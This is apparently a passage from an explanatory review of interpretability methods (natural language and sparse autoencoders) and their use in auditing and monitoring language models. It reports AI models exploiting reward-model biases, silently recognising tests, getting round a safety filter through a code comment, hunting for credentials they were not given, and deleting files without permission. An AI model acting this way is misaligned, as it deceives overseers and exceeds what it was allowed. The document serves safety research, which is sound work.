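Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. NLAs also suggested that the model recognised some tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions from more than 5% of transcripts referred to a test, compared with 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never referred to a test in what it wrote.

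Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on an auditing task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited such biases. Agents with an NLA could discover this without seeing any training data, but an SAE trained on general text did not reliably help. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

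This is the most direct evidence that text can express something a dictionary misses, although the conditions favoured the NLA. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents about these biases. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found the relevant feature, and NLAs for a later layer never mentioned reward models. Agents that could search the documents from which the model had learned about the biases did well without an NLA. Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned further towards safety work with near-term uses (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

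### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can be enough to recover a hidden state without being true of it. Suppose a description says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry", in which case replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would not change the score.

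Some results fit this objection. Šekrst and Geld point to an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the topic also helped more than unrelated ones. A claim seems to improve the reconstruction if it points near the right state, whether or not it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an independent version of the method by Chalnev, in which the right state could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

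Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem and added the resulting difference to the hidden state, the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words are connected to the model's behaviour, but argue that such an edit can't establish whether the state is a plan, a belief or just a tendency towards a certain output.

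An SAE's list of active latents can likewise reconstruct the state at "river" without showing what the model does with any of it. In one respect, reconstruction gives even less support to the latents' names than to an NLA's words. Swapping the names "body of water" and "tax law" would leave the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, because it doesn't use the names, whereas the same swap in an NLA's description would change what the reconstructor produces.

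An SAE has two advantages over a verbalizer. A latent's firing is a simple function of the hidden state, while a verbalizer is a full language model that can add its own plausible guesses. Researchers can also test a latent's name on new texts and then change that latent alone. In an example that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The features came from a kind of transcoder, which is also a learned dictionary. Changing features in such a dictionary can support an explanation that reconstruction alone could not.

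Such tests work best when the name implies a clear prediction. A latent named "the model believes this is a test" would raise the same problem as an NLA description with those words, because it might respond only to artificial-looking prompts. Whether the name is right or the latent responds only to artificiality, it should fire more on evaluations than on ordinary conversations, and less when prompts are more realistic.

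## Use on working models

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on hidden states from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

The best-known latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 of its activations fitted that description. Strong activations fitted well, while weaker ones also occurred on mentions of similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to check whether every mention of the bridge fires the latent. As a basic test, the team used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this latent was the most active each time. It also fires on pictures of the bridge,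 although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team held the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model under study began to describe itself as the bridge.

Some less famous latents are better evidence, because the team tested simpler explanations of them. One fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions written in English. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it seems to represent errors in code. Strengthening it on correct code made the model predict an error message. Reversing it on faulty code made the model predict the output that the corrected code would have given. Another latent fires on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Forcing it on made the model give 3 as the product of 1 and 2. A keyword search could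 not have found either pattern. But these are selected examples, and the edits pushed the latents to three to five times their normal maximum.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias, backdoors in code and dangerous content. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying. They also wrote that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

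### Hidden aims and misaligned personas

Researchers can test an auditing method on a model in which they have planted a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models. Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model, and three uncovered its hidden aim. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

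Semantic search, a simpler method that looks through the training data for texts similar in meaning to a query, also worked well. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, later listed this study among cases where an SAE first seemed to be the best tool but a good alternative was then found. Semantic search needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later version of the audit, SAEs did not reliably make up for this lack of access.

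Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an unintended effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare the activity of latents before and after such fine-tuning. Several latents that had become more active seemed to represent misaligned personas. The one with the strongest effect on behaviour normally fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned.

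A simpler method would be to subtract the original model's average hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting direction might steer the model just as well, but it would not come with texts that suggest what it represents. The SAE provided such texts, which led to the idea that the model had adopted a kind of character.

### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure this before the model's release. The main test put the model in 100 artificial scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

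The researchers looked for latents that had become more active on such tests over training. They chose four, with descriptions such as "fake or suspicious content", and added six found in other ways, including "living in a simulation or dream". They also made four directions without an SAE. One was the hidden state at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the hidden state at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then pushed the model's hidden states away from each of the 14 directions in turn.

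All 14 edits made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Pushing along ten random latents with the same strength reduced the mentions less and led to no misconduct, so the size of the push alone does not explain the effect. The effect also depended on the test, with misconduct rising from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

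With 100 scenarios, a rate of 1% is a single response. The researchers had also tuned the strength of the edits to get the largest effects that left the text coherent. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might mix recognition of tests with something about ethics, or that an edit might have made the model reason less well. The results are still reasonable evidence that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour. They don't suggest that it accounts for most of that behaviour, since even the most effective edits left the rate below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%.

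The SAE was hardly necessary for the edits, since directions made from a single pair of sentences also caused misconduct. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites this work as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The latents contributed more at the earlier stage, when researchers used them to find what had changed in training, because a pair of sentences can only test for a difference that someone has already thought of.

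### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview in training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a larger application, in which latents helped to find misconduct while the model was still in training. The procedure had five steps:

1. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
2. Sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation of each latent in each transcript.
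3. Flag a transcript if this value is above the 99th percentile of a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and remove uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and review the worst by hand.

Steps 4 and 5 are essential because the threshold guarantees false alarms. In a million transcripts that resemble the reference set, each latent would flag about 10,000. A person therefore has to read the flagged transcripts to apply Templeton and colleagues' distinction between knowing about lies and lying.

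In one case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. In another, the model had to delete files but had no tool for doing so, so it emptied them, and a latent named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. The name describes the texts that activate the latent, and its firing doesn't show that the model felt guilt. Both actions were visible in the transcripts, so a language model that read every transcript could probably have found them too.

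Latents added more information when the model's text did not reveal what it was doing. In one case, a safety filter had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting when starting the script. The comment didn't mention evasion or secrecy, but latents for both fired as the model wrote it. Anthropic also used a tool that describes hidden states in English, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who saw only the latents could easily have taken them as proof of deceit.

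In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired repeatedly. Steering this latent in either direction reduced the search. Weakening it made the model work on the task by ordinary means, and strengthening it made the model more often call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic thinks that such latents carry both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. If so, a latent's name can be accurate without showing whether strengthening the latent will increase or reduce the behaviour.

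The effects of single latents also often changed during the later stages of training, so a check on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Anthropic did these analyses on several early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. When the researchers looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, they tested latents alongside directions for emotions and character traits, and the reliable effects they report came from the emotions and traits. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less.

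### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The clearest negative result comes from Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some prompts and tested them on others with new jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to be less prone to this, and so to work better on new jailbreaks.

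The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on prompts like its training prompts, but distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original hidden states, and these probes did worse on new jailbreaks too. This matters more for the claim that SAEs translate hidden states than the results for small sets of latents do, because a reconstruction includes the contribution of every active latent. The SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to read, so choosing better latents could not have solved the whole problem.

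The team decided to put less work into basic SAE research. In a discussion that Marks reposted, one of its members said this experiment was only part of the reason. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had shown faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models and was choosing problems where it could measure progress directly.

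Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe with new kinds of prompts. Marks argued that there was never much reason to think relying on fewer concepts would help. The team member replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAE missed the concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

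Another participant took up the last possibility, that the model might have a concept that agrees with the human labels in 98% of cases and differs in the rest. A latent for that concept would predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them, even though it would represent the model's concept more accurately. The participant suggested testing whether latents predict when the model will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of translation because it would compare the latents with the model's behaviour instead of people's labels.

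### Discovery instead of detection

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs as useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. They accept that SAEs do poorly when people already know the concept, since labelled examples then allow a more direct method.

Their main example is a method for finding patterns in collections of text, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Suppose editors at a news site want to know what makes people click on headlines. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" is a hypothesis that researchers can test on other headlines. On real datasets, the method produced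 about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with, and it needed far less computing than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

This supports the defence well, because the comparison included rival methods and a poor description would fail on new headlines. But the findings are about headlines and readers, and they would be just as useful if the embedding model made no use of the latents. They therefore support the claim that latents are coherent but provide little evidence about how a network works.

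It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool for discovering things about a model. A member of the DeepMind team compared them to clustering, which can also suggest hypotheses without finding a network's true units. The same researcher noted that methods that only examine a model's outputs might suggest equally good hypotheses without the compute needed to train an SAE.

Marks thinks only about 35% of the value of interpretability lies in discovering unexpected problems. He expects more value from removing a known but unwanted concept when nobody has the labelled data to isolate it. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They read descriptions of its latents and switched off the gender-related ones, without using any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting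 gendered words from the biographies also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the method to help where no list of words would be enough.

### A protein model checked against known biology

Biology allows a stricter check of discovered concepts, because databases record the function of many parts of proteins. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the SAE splits up the hidden state at each position in the chain. They used an SAE from an earlier study, with 2,048 latents, and about 196,000 positions from annotated proteins.

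Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the intruder test for 141 latents that fire fairly rarely, with stretches of protein instead of text. It found the intruder at least half the time for only 17 latents (12%).

Some latents may have failed partly because of the judge, Claude. In a preliminary check on 20 latents that clearly stood for one amino acid each, its accuracy was 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. The main test used the longer limit, but Claude still seemed to rely mostly on which amino acids were marked. A simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36% of all trials, against Claude's 34%, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. A latent that fires on different amino acids with the same function could therefore fail even if it is coherent.

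Jedryszek and Crook then tested the descriptions of the 17 latents against the database. A description such as "zinc-binding histidines and cysteines" specifies both the amino acids and their context. Histidine and cysteine bind zinc more often than other amino acids do, so a latent that fired on them at random would still seem to favour zinc-binding sites. The researchers therefore compared the histidines and cysteines that fired the latent only with other histidines and cysteines. If 2% of these bind zinc in general, but 20% of those that fire the latent do, the enrichment is tenfold.

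All the claims about amino acids held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. Some of the other five may have failed for lack of data. Four zinc latents, including one that had narrowly failed the intruder test, had enrichments between 6 and 13. The most specific latent fires on the histidine in a three-part sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. It fired on 9 of the 23 examples in the data, an enrichment of 114, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contain the sequence.

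Of the 17 latents that reappeared in SAEs trained from other seeds, 9 passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the other 124. But selecting latents by reappearance would have missed all four zinc latents and the kinase latent, which fell below the cutoff. A simpler filter, which kept latents that fire mostly on one amino acid, selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17 that passed the test, and retained more of those tied to functional sites. The researchers thought of this filter only after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new latents.

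The study shows that an SAE can pick out real biological functions without labels, but these functions were already in the database, so they are rediscoveries. Jedryszek and Crook also did not change any latents, so it is unknown whether Boltz-1 uses them to predict structures.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic continued to work on SAEs in 2026. The June issue of *Circuits Updates* includes a project by Der, Kamath and Thompson on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. In December, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That aim had motivated much of the earlier work on SAEs, but the team now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

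According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now builds monitors on text-based tools and runs them on models in use. Lindsey argues that such monitors are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. However, the team does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
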